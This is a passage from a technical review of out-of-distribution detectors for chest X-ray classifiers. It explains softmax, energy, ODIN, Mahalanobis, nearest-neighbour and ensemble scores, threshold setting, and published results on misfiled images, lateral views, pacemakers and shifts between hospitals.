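T is a constant called the temperature, usually 1. The two sets of logits have energies of −8.0 and −4.0. The detector flags high energy, so it would treat the second image as more unusual. With real images, Liu and colleagues compared a photograph of the kind the network was trained on with one from a dataset of house numbers. The top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99 respectively, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

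"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" argues that low energy corresponds to a high probability density for the image, but ordinary softmax training doesn't guarantee this. The training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same constant to all of an image's logits would change its energy but not the loss. Familiar images often get higher logits, but that is a by-product of training.

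ODIN, short for out-of-distribution detector for neural networks, adds two steps to the softmax score. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, divide the logits by a temperature of up to 1,000 before the softmax, and they alter the image slightly before scoring it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T))

Here S(x; T) is the largest softmax probability at temperature T, and the gradient ∇ measures how S responds to a small change in each pixel. The detector changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises S. The network then scores the altered image, and the detector flags it if S is still below the threshold. Liang and colleagues observed that the alteration tends to raise S more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their scores. This requires a forward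 pass, a backward pass to get the gradient and a second forward pass, roughly three to four times the computation of a plain prediction.

With only two classes, temperature can't change how images rank by confidence, because the larger probability is the sigmoid of |z_1 − z_2|/T, which keeps the same order for any T. Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested ODIN on a classifier that separates cardiomegaly from pneumothorax in CheXpert images and found the same detection AUROC at every temperature. Temperature still mattered for setting a threshold, because at the training temperature of 1, ODIN's pixel changes pushed almost every confidence close to 1. A temperature of 5 spread the values out again.

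### Normal radiographs and multi-label outputs

The softmax baseline assumes that a confident classifier has at least one high output. This assumption fails for a multi-label classifier, which should give a normal chest a low probability for every finding. The table shows three invented images scored by a classifier with four findings. JointEnergy is a multi-label score explained below.

| Image | Four outputs | Maximum (flag if low) | Mean entropy (flag if high) | Energy (flag if high) | JointEnergy (flag if low) |
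|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently normal | 0.03, 0.02, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 2.17 | 0.11 |
| One clear finding | 0.03, 0.02, 0.95, 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.12 | −2.95 | 3.06 |
| Undecided | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −1.39 | 2.77 |

On the maximum, the energy and JointEnergy, the confidently normal image is the most suspicious of the three, more so than an image about which the classifier has no idea. Only the entropy treats it as an easy case, because this version computes the entropy of each finding separately and takes the average:

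H = average over findings of [−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

Probabilities of 0.03 and 0.97 then count as equally certain. The largest possible value is 0.69, reached when every output is 0.5. The maximum can be fixed in a similar way, by taking the larger of p and 1 − p for each finding and then using the lowest of these values. The normal image would then score 0.95 instead of 0.05.

Applying a softmax to the logits does not help. The normal image would then get a top probability of 0.46, for a finding to which the classifier gives a 5% probability. An image with two almost certain findings, say with logits of 4, 4, −4 and −4, would get only 0.50, because softmax probabilities must sum to 1 and the two findings split nearly all of that total.

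In practice, a detector based on the maximum output would flag only some normal radiographs, because its threshold is set using the training hospital's own images. If half of those images are normal, the lowest 5% of scores all belong to normal images, so a threshold set there would falsely flag the most clearly normal patients. An unfamiliar image with low outputs would be hard to distinguish from the other normal images. Per-finding entropy has the opposite weakness, because a knee radiograph with low probabilities for all chest findings has low entropy and passes as a confidently normal chest.

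The usual reason to prefer energy is that softmax discards the overall level of the logits. This reason doesn't apply to a multi-label classifier with sigmoid outputs, which preserve that level because each probability corresponds to exactly one logit. The maximum, the entropy and the energy are therefore different summaries of the same fourteen numbers, and none contains information that is missing from the probabilities. ODIN's temperature also no longer affects how images rank by their maximum, because it divides every logit by the same number.

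Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, designed JointEnergy for photographs with several objects in them. They view each sigmoid as a softmax with two logits, 0 and z, compute the energy for each label, reverse its sign and add up the results:

JointEnergy = log(1 + e^(z_1)) + … + log(1 + e^(z_K))

Each term is close to 0 when the label is absent and close to z when it is clearly present, so the sum grows with the number of objects the network recognises. Adding the raw logits instead works much worse, with a detection AUROC of 0.62 against 0.93 on one collection of photographs, probably because large negative logits for the absent objects swamp the sum.

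Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues define an out-of-distribution image as one that contains none of the known labels, so JointEnergy suits their task. By that definition, a radiograph without any of the fourteen findings would also be out-of-distribution. JointEnergy scores images with several strong findings as the most familiar, so if a new hospital had sicker patients, its images could score as more familiar than those from the training hospital.

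Adding an output for normality gets around part of this problem. Almughamisi, Abosamra and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness*, trained a classifier on VinBigData, a competition dataset of 15,000 radiographs from Hanoi. The network joins a convolutional branch (ConvNeXtV2) to a vision transformer (ViT). It has fourteen outputs for abnormalities and a fifteenth for "no finding", which is the label of 70.7% of the images. A normal chest should now produce one high output, so the maximum makes sense again. They attached four detectors:

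- The maximum of the fifteen sigmoid probabilities, with a flag when it is low.
- The entropy of each output, averaged over all fifteen.
- The energy formula for softmax classifiers, applied without change to the fifteen sigmoid logits.
- A simplified Mahalanobis distance in the combined feature vector of the two branches, which has 1,792 numbers.

The image counts as out-of-distribution if any of the four raises a flag. Almughamisi and colleagues show the calculation for a radiograph of a foot, which the classifier labelled "no finding":

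| Score | Foot radiograph | Threshold | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.541 | below 0.768 | Yes |
| Mean entropy | 0.262 | above 0.300 | No |
| Energy | −0.937 | above −1.599 | Yes |
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.65 | above 55.56 | Yes |

The entropy score probably missed the foot radiograph because it is an average. The highest output, 0.541, is about as uncertain as an output can be, but one output out of fifteen can add at most 0.046 to the mean. If most of the abnormality outputs are confidently low, the mean stays low.

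### Scores from several networks

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained for the same task from different random starting weights, with the training images in a different order. The usual score averages the probabilities of the M networks and then treats the average like the output of a single classifier:

p̄ = (p_1 + … + p_M) / M

Berger and colleagues averaged the class probabilities from an ensemble of networks and flagged images whose highest average was low. They also tried an ensemble that combined Mahalanobis distances instead of probabilities. Training and prediction times grow in proportion to the number of networks, so five take about five times as long as one.

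Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. It is normally inactive after training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it active, runs the same radiograph through the network several times with different units switched off, and averages the results. This requires a network trained with dropout, and not every published classifier was. The method avoids training several networks, but prediction still takes several full passes unless dropout acts only near the final layer, in which case the earlier layers can run once.

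Averaging the networks' probabilities can give the same score to two situations that a hospital might want to distinguish. Suppose two networks both give an effusion a probability of 0.5 on one image, while on another image one gives 0.01 and the other 0.99. The average is 0.5 for both images, so any score computed from the average is also the same for both. On the first image both networks are uncertain, perhaps because a faint haze could be fluid or nothing. On the second they strongly disagree, which suggests that the training images didn't determine how to classify an image like this one.

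Entropy can separate the two. For a single finding,

entropy of the average = average of the entropies + disagreement

The entropy of the average is 0.69 for both images. For the ambiguous haze, both networks give 0.5, so each has an entropy of 0.69 and the disagreement is 0. For the other image, they give 0.01 and 0.99, so each has an entropy of only 0.06 and the disagreement is 0.64. A detector that uses disagreement alone would flag only the second image. Disagreement seems better suited to detecting unfamiliar images, because ambiguous radiographs are common at the training hospital too. It can't help when the networks all make the same mistake, which could well happen when they share an architecture and a training set. The ensemble results of Berger and colleagues are for averaged confidence, so we can't infer from them how well disagreement would have done.

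### Mahalanobis distance

Feature scores bypass the logits. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the Mahalanobis detector, and Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, set out how it works for radiographs. The common version, with one covariance matrix for all classes, has five steps:

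1. Run every training image through the finished classifier and keep its feature vector h.
2. Average the vectors of each class c to get a class mean μ_c.
3. Compute the covariance matrix C, which records how much each feature varies around its class mean and how strongly each pair of features varies together.
4. For a new image, compute the squared distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.
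5. Flag the image if that distance is above the threshold.

The squared distance is

d² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

An example with two features shows the role of C⁻¹. Say that both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and that they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Inverting the 2 × 2 covariance matrix gives

d² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

for an image with feature values a and b. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, about 2.83. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 0.8/0.19 ≈ 4.2 and 15.2/0.19 = 80. Two high values together are nothing special, because the features tend to move together. One high and one low value is a combination that the training images almost never show. If the features follow a bell curve, about 12% of training images are at least as far out as the first point and practically none as far as the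 second.

Neither feature is unusual on its own at the second point, since for each feature about one training image in twenty has a value of 2 or more in either direction. The detector is useful because it can pick up unusual combinations of ordinary values. However, a large distance doesn't necessarily affect the classifier's answer. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so a change perpendicular to the weights of all fourteen findings alters d² but none of the logits.

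The covariance matrix must be estimated from enough images. With 1,024 features it has 524,800 distinct entries, and *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) notes that the usual estimate has no inverse when there are fewer images than features. Almughamisi and colleagues had 1,792 features but only 67 training images with a pneumothorax, so a separate matrix for that class would be impossible to invert.

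Most versions therefore share one covariance matrix among the classes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as the average of the class covariance matrices, weighted by the number of images in each class. The covariance of the whole dataset would also include the distances between the class means and so overstate the typical spread. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) also attributes the sharing to single classes often having too few examples. Anthony and Kamnitsas describe computing a separate matrix for each class, which is feasible with two large classes, as in their experiments.

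Almughamisi and colleagues went further and ignored the correlations. Their version uses a single mean for all images and only the variance σ_i² of each feature, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero:

d² = sum over features of (h_i − μ_i)² / (σ_i² + ε)

This is stable and takes little compute, but it gives the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) the same squared distance of 8, so it misses the difference the example was meant to show. Thresholds also have to account for the number of features. With 1,792 features that each contribute about 1 to the squared distance, a typical training image is around 42 from the mean, the square root of 1,792. The foot image's distance of 71.65 is less than twice that.

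It isn't obvious how to define the classes when a patient can have cardiomegaly and an effusion at once, and using a single mean avoids the question. Berger and colleagues selected CheXpert images so that the classes didn't overlap. For their tests on real images, Anthony and Kamnitsas trained classifiers that decide only whether an effusion is present. A hospital with a fourteen-finding classifier can't do either, so these results may not apply there.

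The detector also depends on the layer that supplies the features. The last hidden layer is the usual choice, but Anthony and Kamnitsas average each layer's feature maps over all positions in the image, which yields a vector for any layer. Earlier layers respond more to edges and texture, later ones more to patterns that matter for the findings, and tests described later show that the best layer depends on what is unusual about the image. The 2018 paper combined layers in a weighted sum:

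score = α_1 d_1² + … + α_L d_L²

The weights α came from a logistic regression. The method also altered the pixels, as ODIN does, but to bring the image closer to the nearest class mean.

Anthony and Kamnitsas propose several detectors at different depths of the network. They divide it into four parts at the points where the resolution is reduced. Within each part, they standardize each layer's distance using its mean and standard deviation on the training images, so that no single layer dominates, and add up the results. Each part has its own score and threshold.

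### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour detector does not assume that the features follow a bell curve. The version in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) first divides each feature vector by its length. It then measures the Euclidean distance from the new image's vector to that of every training image and uses the k-th smallest distance as its score. A larger k requires several similar training images before a new image looks familiar, whereas with k = 1 a single odd training image would be enough.

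The method therefore works when the training images form several clusters of uneven shape, whereas a Mahalanobis detector with a single mean would place the centre in the empty space between them. Dividing each feature vector by its length discards some information, because the length affects the size of the logits.

One drawback is storage. With 1,024 features per image, the feature vectors for all 112,120 NIH images would take about 460 megabytes, compared with about 4 for a covariance matrix, though a hospital server can manage that. Privacy may be the bigger obstacle. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, raise privacy concerns about detectors that keep the training images themselves, and a manufacturer may be reluctant to ship even feature vectors computed from patients' radiographs.

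The costs of the different methods compare as follows. All of them also need a threshold.

| Detector | Preparation | Work for each new image | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability, entropy, energy | None | One pass | None, or a temperature |
| ODIN | None | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Temperature, size of pixel change |
| Deep ensemble | Training M networks | M passes | Number of networks |
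| Monte Carlo dropout | Training with dropout | Usually several full passes | Dropout rate, number of passes |
| Mahalanobis distance | One pass over the training images | One pass and a matrix calculation | Layer, and size of pixel change if used |
| Nearest neighbours | One pass over the training images, with all vectors kept | One pass and a search | Layer, k |

Cao and colleagues found that all their detectors were fast enough to use as images arrive, but the Mahalanobis detector took much longer to set up and run than the other classifier-based methods. They used the variant that alters the pixels, which needs a backward pass. The plain version doesn't need that pass and should be a good deal faster, since the matrix calculation takes only about a million multiplications, far fewer than the network itself.

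### Setting the threshold

The standard way to set a threshold requires only images from the training hospital, without diagnostic labels. The developer scores images that the network wasn't trained on and picks the value that 5% of them exceed, or fall below if low scores are suspicious. Training images would be a poor choice because the network has adapted to them, so new images from the same hospital would tend to look slightly more unusual and be flagged more often than intended.

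The detector will then flag about 5% of ordinary radiographs. A hospital that takes 200 radiographs a day gets about ten false flags a day. If one image a day is out of place, such as a misfiled knee, and the detector always catches it, about ten out of every eleven flags are false. Lowering the rate to 1% would leave about two false flags a day, but the detector would miss more of the unusual images.

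The 5% false-alarm rate is an estimate. Almughamisi and colleagues set their thresholds on 400 images, and with that few images, the actual rate for one score could easily be anywhere from 3% to 7%. At 200 radiographs a day, that range is six to fourteen false flags.

Combining detectors adds false alarms. Four scores that each flag 5% of ordinary images will together flag between 5%, if they all flag the same images, and 20%, if they never flag the same one. If the scores were independent, they would flag 18.5%, or 37 images a day, and keeping the total at 5% would require a rate of about 1.3% for each. Almughamisi and colleagues report that their combined rule flagged 14 of 400 in-distribution images, or 3.5%. This is hard to reconcile with their thresholds, since a single score with a 5% threshold flags 20 of the 400 images used to set it. A different sample could produce 14 by chance,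 but the expected number is at least 20 and probably higher, so 3.5% is likely to be an underestimate.

Research papers often summarise this trade-off with FPR95, which has two definitions. Liang et al. and Liu et al. set the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution images pass, and report the share of out-of-distribution images that also pass. Almughamisi et al. set it so that the detector catches 95% of out-of-distribution images, and report the share of in-distribution images it wrongly flags. Lower is better under both definitions, but the values aren't comparable.

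The flags can indicate a shift at a new hospital only if the developer keeps the old threshold. A threshold reset on that hospital's images would again flag 5% of them, however different they were from the training images.

### Detectors tuned on example outliers

Setting the threshold requires only ordinary images, but researchers chose other settings in some detectors using known out-of-distribution images, or outliers, which greatly affects how to interpret the test results. For ODIN, Liang and colleagues tried ten temperatures and 21 sizes of pixel change, picked the best combination using 1,000 images from each outlier dataset, and then tested the detector on the remaining images of the same dataset. The layer weights in the 2018 Mahalanobis detector also came from a regression fitted to outliers.

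Other methods also train on outliers. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish in-distribution images from outliers by their feature vectors. A second version of Liu and colleagues' energy detector retrains the network to assign lower energy to familiar images and higher energy to a large collection of unrelated photographs. Retraining changes the network's weights, so a medical product would presumably need a new evaluation of its diagnostic accuracy.

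Whether tuning a detector on one kind of outlier helps it detect another is disputed. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of outliers for tuning ODIN appears to be unimportant. But Anthony and Kamnitsas added artificial squares and rings to radiographs and found that the best layer weights for detecting one shape worsened detection of the other. These claims could both be true, since they are about different detectors. For images unrelated to the task, Cao and colleagues drew three of 14 groups at random for fitting the detectors and tested on the others, which is fairer than testing on more of the same outliers. The groups included random noise and radiographs of five other body parts.

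Some detector settings can be chosen without real out-of-distribution images. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) revises the search for the size of the pixel change so that it needs no such data. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), Park, Awadalla and colleagues set the size for their Mahalanobis detector using adversarial images, which are altered on purpose to fool the classifier. The maximum probability, entropy and plain energy scores have no settings to tune except the threshold and, at most, a temperature.

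To tune a detector on outliers from a new hospital, a developer must already have radiographs from that hospital, and could instead use them to train a network to recognise its images, as Zech and colleagues did. Neither the detector nor the network would be guaranteed to work at a third hospital with different scanners and different markers in the corner of the image.

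## What the detectors flag, from unrelated images to another hospital's radiographs

Detectors do well when the outliers are radiographs of hands and knees, but much worse when they are chest radiographs with something unfamiliar in them. For site shift, the most relevant outliers are ordinary frontal chest radiographs from another hospital, which researchers seem to have tested least. The few published results are hard to interpret because public datasets differ from one another in more than their hospitals and scanners.

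If the scores of familiar and outlying images follow bell curves of the same width, and the threshold flags 5% of familiar images, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 flags about 90% of the outliers. At 0.85 it flags 43%, at 0.75 about 24%, and at 0.58 about 9%. Real scores don't follow such regular curves, so these figures are only rough guides.

### Radiographs of other body parts

To test how well detectors catch misfiled radiographs of other body parts, Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2023), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, trained CheXNet on NIH images, with a fifteenth output for "no finding". They compared 22,433 NIH test images with 3,860 images from each of three collections: IRMA (many body parts, with the chest radiographs taken out), MURA (arms, hands and shoulders) and Bone Age (children's hands). The detection AUROCs were:

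| Detector | IRMA | MURA | Bone Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit (MaxLogit) | 0.675 | 0.716 | 0.786 |
| Largest label energy (MaxEnergy) | 0.672 | 0.712 | 0.788 |
| Mahalanobis distance, last hidden layer | 0.973 | 0.985 | 0.988 |
| Self-supervised training | 0.512 | 0.477 | 0.439 |
| In-distribution voting, trained with photographs | 0.938 | 0.898 | 0.903 |
| In-distribution voting, trained with photographs and IRMA images | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

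The first two rows are almost the same, as expected, because a label's energy, log(1 + e^z), rises with its logit, so the largest energy and the largest logit should rank images in the same order. By the bell-curve estimate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.72 would flag only about one limb image in five, while the Mahalanobis detector would flag about nine in ten.

The gap between the output scores and the distance score is large for scores from the same network. Wollek and colleagues attribute it to "label overfitting", meaning that the outputs have adapted to the assumption that every image shows a chest. The features still contain information that separates chests from other images, but the last layer discards much of it.

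Their own method, in-distribution voting, adds non-chest images to the training set with a target of zero for all fifteen outputs, and accepts a new image if at least one output exceeds its threshold. With 3,088 added images, the classifier's mean diagnostic AUROC stayed about the same, at 0.824 to 0.833 compared with 0.830 without them. With 217,818 added photographs, far more than the 78,468 NIH training images, the AUROC fell to about 0.80.

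Detection also depended on which outlier images were added in training. A network trained with children's hands as the only outliers had a detection AUROC of 1.00 on new hand radiographs but 0.71 on IRMA. This supports Anthony and Kamnitsas in the dispute over tuning, since a detector fitted to one kind of outlier can do badly on another even when a person can easily spot both.

The Mahalanobis result may not hold for other networks. *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging* (Karimi, Farnia and Bae, 2025) lists an AUROC of 0.807 and a false-positive rate of 69% for a Mahalanobis detector on IRMA. The formula doesn't specify which network, layer or covariance estimate to use, and these choices could explain a gap of that size.

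Cosine similarity also detected far shift well. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, trained a VGG16 network to separate normal from abnormal NIH radiographs, then computed the cosine similarity between each image's feature vector and the average NIH feature vector. Using a rule from factory quality control, they flagged any image whose value lay more than three standard deviations from the training average. This flagged 98.4% of the outliers, which included CT, MRI, ultrasound and bone X-ray images, and only 0.9% of the NIH images. Mahalanobis distance on the same features was slightly worse, flagging 97.1% of the outliers and 1.5% of the NIH images. Simple statistics such as the mean and spread of the grey levels were not enough to separate chest radiographs from the other images.

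Zamzmi and colleagues also tried features from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image and rebuild it. With the same cosine rule, these features caught 91% of the non-chest images. But when the team trained an autoencoder on CT slices, it caught only 1.4% of the slices in the wrong plane. So even for far shift, a detector that works on one kind of image needs to be tested again on another.

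### Side views and children's chests

A lateral chest radiograph is closer to the training images than a knee radiograph is, because it shows the same organs from the side. In *FRODO*, an early test, Çallı, Murphy and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 to detect emphysema in 38,353 NIH images and measured the Mahalanobis distance at five depths of the network. Their 14,821 outliers came from their own hospital, Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, and included lateral chest images, other body parts, and frontal images that were very noisy or cut off much of the lungs. The distance at the best layer, in the middle of the network, detected these outliers with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.80 for the maximum probability.

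Lateral views were the hardest to detect. With the threshold set to catch 99% of all outliers, the detector caught 90% of the lateral images and all of the other kinds. Lateral images must therefore have made up only about a tenth of the outliers, so the 99% mostly reflects easier images. Many of the NIH images flagged in error had poor collimation (a badly framed X-ray beam), artefacts or foreign objects. A hospital with many very ill patients might get such images often.

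A bigger problem, which Çallı and colleagues acknowledge, is that all the familiar images came from NIH and all the outliers from Radboud. A detector that responded only to some feature of Radboud's files would have scored just as well. Ordinary frontal radiographs from Radboud would have been a useful control. If the detector had passed them, it must have been responding to the view when it flagged the lateral images. If it had flagged them too, the experiment would have been a test of site shift.

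Later work avoided this by taking both frontal and lateral views from one collection. Karimi and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on frontal MIMIC-CXR images to produce artificial ones. For each new radiograph, the method searches for the most similar artificial image, then runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples have the same distribution. It flags the radiograph if the p-value is below 0.05. The best setting classified 97.5% of images correctly, flagging 95% of the lateral images and none of the frontal ones.

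The GAN's 97.5% accuracy came from the best of five settings, and the worst reached 82.5%. Choosing the best setting from the reported results probably makes the method look better than it would on new images. A standard edge detector reached 83% and a comparison of grey-level histograms 73.5%, so a large part of this task is easy. When lateral images were the familiar class and frontal ones the outliers, the GAN's best accuracy fell to 92.5%.

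Cao and colleagues had run a similar comparison in 2020, as part of a benchmark with three levels of difficulty. The first level contained images unrelated to the task, the second contained chest radiographs of the wrong kind, and the third contained chest radiographs with findings the classifier had never learned. For a classifier trained on frontal NIH images, the wrong kinds were lateral views, AP views, AP views of patients lying down, and radiographs of children. Many detectors handled the second level adequately.

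However, all four groups came from PadChest, so the hospital changed along with the view or the age. AP views shouldn't count as the wrong kind of image for an NIH classifier, because many NIH images are AP views. An adult AP image in PadChest differs from one in the NIH collection mainly in the hospital it came from. Cao and colleagues also fitted each detector on one of the four PadChest groups and tested it on the other three, which helped the detectors pick up this difference. A detector could learn what PadChest files look like from the children's images and then use that to catch the lateral ones.

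Their second experiment is more convincing on this point because the hospital stayed the same. The classifier was trained on lateral PadChest images, and its second-level outliers were other PadChest views. Many detectors again did well. Together with the MIMIC-CXR result, this makes it fairly clear that a detector can respond to a wrong view even when the hospital doesn't change.

The evidence on children is weaker. When Zamzmi and colleagues applied their rule to 5,856 paediatric chest radiographs, it flagged 85.4% of them. A competing method, which trains a network to map all familiar images close to one point, flagged 68.5%. The children's images came from a different source than the NIH ones, so we can't tell how much age contributed to these rates.

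In the test with children, the detector also flagged 14.9% of the familiar NIH images, compared with about 0.9% in the test with CT and bone images. Limits three standard deviations from the average should flag only about 0.3% of familiar images if the values follow a bell curve. The choice of outliers can't affect how many NIH images a fixed rule flags, so the features, the limits or the set of NIH images must have differed between the two tests. At a hospital that takes 200 adult radiographs a day, a 14.9% rate would mean about 30 false flags daily.

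The same study simulated a hospital that receives 100 images a day for two months. In the first month, at most 1% of the images were outliers. In the second, 2% to 4% were not chest radiographs. The daily average cosine mostly stayed within its limits, because a few odd images barely change the average of a hundred. A cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations from day to day, crossed its threshold on day 31, the first day of the change. It also responded quickly when 3% to 5% of the images were of children, but it raised false flags before the change. Zamzmi and colleagues note that such a flag does not identify its cause, which might be the patients, the site or the way staff acquired the images.

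### Unseen findings, pacemakers and women's radiographs

The detectors performed much worse at the third level of the benchmark. Cao and colleagues trained one classifier on ten of the fourteen NIH findings and used images of the other four (cardiomegaly, nodules, masses and pneumothorax) as outliers. The hospital, view and file preparation were now the same for both groups. Although each detector had one of the four unseen findings to learn from, none was significantly more accurate than chance across the repeated trials. The same was true for the lateral PadChest images.

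Two later studies used CheXpert for similar tests. Berger and colleagues trained one classifier to separate cardiomegaly from pneumothorax, with fractures as outliers, and another to separate lung opacity from pleural effusion, with fractures or pneumonia as outliers. Anthony and Kamnitsas trained classifiers to detect effusion in patients with no medical devices, and used patients with pacemakers as outliers. They then trained on men without devices and used women without devices as outliers. They labelled half of the frontal CheXpert images for devices by hand because the dataset's own device label wasn't good enough. The table gives the detection AUROCs. The first two columns are from Berger and colleagues, and the last two are from Anthony and Kamnitsas's ResNet-18.

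| Detector | Fractures | Fractures or pneumonia | Pacemakers | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.678 | 0.458 | 0.584 | 0.570 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.696 | 0.519 | 0.584 | 0.570 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.704 | 0.445 | 0.597 | 0.583 |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 0.580 | 0.526 | 0.571 | 0.556 |
| ODIN | 0.841 | 0.862 | 0.661 | 0.604 |
| Mahalanobis, best single layer | not tested | not tested | 0.751 | 0.722 |

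Apart from ODIN and the best-layer row, these scores are poor. A pacemaker is a metal case with wires running to the heart, and anyone looking at the image would see it. Yet with an AUROC of 0.58, the maximum probability would flag about 9% of patients with a pacemaker at a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of those without. Ensembles, which take several times as much computation to run, improved on a single network by less than 0.03 in three of the tests and did slightly worse in the fourth.

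Two values in the second column are below 0.5, which means the classifier tended to be more confident about the outliers than about familiar images. Pneumonia often appears as an opacity in the lung, and "lung opacity" was one of the two training classes, so some of these outliers may have looked like good examples of that class.

The Mahalanobis detector was the best single-network method when Berger and colleagues tested it on photographs, with an AUROC of 0.984 for telling house numbers from animals and vehicles. On radiographs, its AUROC for detecting fractures was only 0.60. They first suspected that the radiograph network's last hidden layer, with about 400,000 values, was too large for the method, but shrinking the layer lowered the AUROC to 0.56 or less. Plots of the features suggested that the detector did poorly because the two training classes overlapped with each other and the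 fractures overlapped with both, so no threshold on distance could have separated them well.

ODIN's results are harder to explain. Its small pixel changes produced all of its gain, raising the AUROC on the fracture-or-pneumonia test from 0.458 to about 0.86. No other test of unseen findings comes close to that figure. Cao and colleagues found that ODIN could not beat chance, and Anthony and Kamnitsas found only 0.60 to 0.70 across two networks, even though they used the outliers to choose its settings. The classifier could explain the difference, since Berger and colleagues used two classes and only images whose labels did not overlap. ODIN still beat the other output scores in the 2023 tests, but by much less. It is unlikely to reach an AUROC of 0.86 on a classifier with fourteen findings.

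Anthony and Kamnitsas present the best-layer row as an upper bound, because they needed the outliers to identify that layer. In their earlier tests with artificial squares and rings, they measured the Mahalanobis distance after every operation in the network. Large grey squares were easier to detect than small ones, and squares were easiest to detect in early layers. White rings were easiest to detect at a different depth. Detection was poor at the last hidden layer, which is the usual choice. The real outliers followed the same pattern. In ResNet-18, pacemakers were most detectable after operation 51 and women's radiographs after operation 44. In 2019, *FRODO* had also reported its best results in the middle of a network, though for much easier outliers.

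A developer who doesn't know what will go wrong can't pick the best layer in advance, but can add up the distances from all the layers with equal weights. With only the last hidden layer left out, the sum gave 0.714 for pacemakers and 0.703 for women with ResNet-18, and 0.674 and 0.667 with VGG16. With that layer included, the ResNet-18 values were 0.645 and 0.643. The sum needs no example outliers, but the decision to drop the last layer came from seeing the results.

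The other option is to use four detectors at different depths and flag an image if any one detector's score exceeds its threshold. On both kinds of outlier together, this reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 71.4%, compared with 67.6% for the equal-weight sum. Anthony and Kamnitsas searched for the four thresholds using the same kinds of outliers, so they describe this result, too, as an upper bound. Even that accuracy could mean missing three in ten outliers while falsely flagging nearly three in ten ordinary images.

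### Frontal radiographs from another hospital

Few studies directly test a detector built on one hospital's radiographs by having it score individual frontal images from another. This may be partly because benchmarks for photographs in the wider field usually define outliers by their content. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a large benchmark, counts a blurry picture of a dog as in-distribution if dogs are among the classifier's classes, because the classifier should still recognise it. By that rule, an effusion imaged on an unfamiliar scanner is in-distribution, and flagging it would be an error. A hospital that wants to know about a change of scanner needs such images flagged, but a detector that scores well on such a benchmark may have been chosen for ignoring that kind of change.

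A further experiment by Zamzmi and colleagues is the closest match to a change of hospital. They set the detector's limits on NIH images and applied them to PadChest. The detector flagged 85.2% of the PadChest images and 17.4% of the NIH images, so it clearly responded to the change of dataset. But the high false-alarm rate makes it less useful, since a hospital much like NIH would get about 35 flags for every 200 radiographs before anything had changed.

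*From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) addresses a different problem. It tests detectors meant to catch computer-generated radiographs before they enter a dataset. One version of the detector uses features from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, and another uses features from MedGemma, a medical one. The researchers set the threshold to flag 5% of genuine NIH images, then scored 957 genuine radiographs from Open-I, the Indiana collection that Zech and colleagues also used. Every flag on the Open-I images was therefore an error caused by the change of dataset.

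| Detector, with its threshold set on NIH images | New images | NIH images flagged | New images flagged | Implied detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance, VGG16 features | PadChest | 17.4% | 85.2% | about 0.92 |
| Synthetic-image detector, DINOv3 features | Open-I | 5% (target) | 59.4% | about 0.91 |
| Synthetic-image detector, MedGemma features | Open-I | 5% (target) | 15.9% | about 0.68 |

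The last column is a bell-curve estimate from the two flag rates and does not come from the papers. The two lower rows are also indirect evidence, because a score trained to separate real from generated images need not measure how unfamiliar an image is. But they do show how much the features matter, since one set produced nearly four times as many flags as the other on the same radiographs at the same target rate. At 200 radiographs a day, a hospital expecting ten flags would get about 119 with one set and about 32 with the other. Perhaps a network trained on medical images learns to disregard differences in exposure and processing, but a single comparison can't establish that.

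All three results are for scores computed from features. It is hard to find comparable figures for softmax or ensemble scores when a classifier is trained on one of the large public datasets and tested on individual images from another. The results on pacemakers and unseen findings give little reason to expect high figures, although a change of hospital may alter the whole image, while a pacemaker alters only a small part of it. Bungert and colleagues did hold out whole datasets, but mainly to test whether confidence scores identify wrong predictions.

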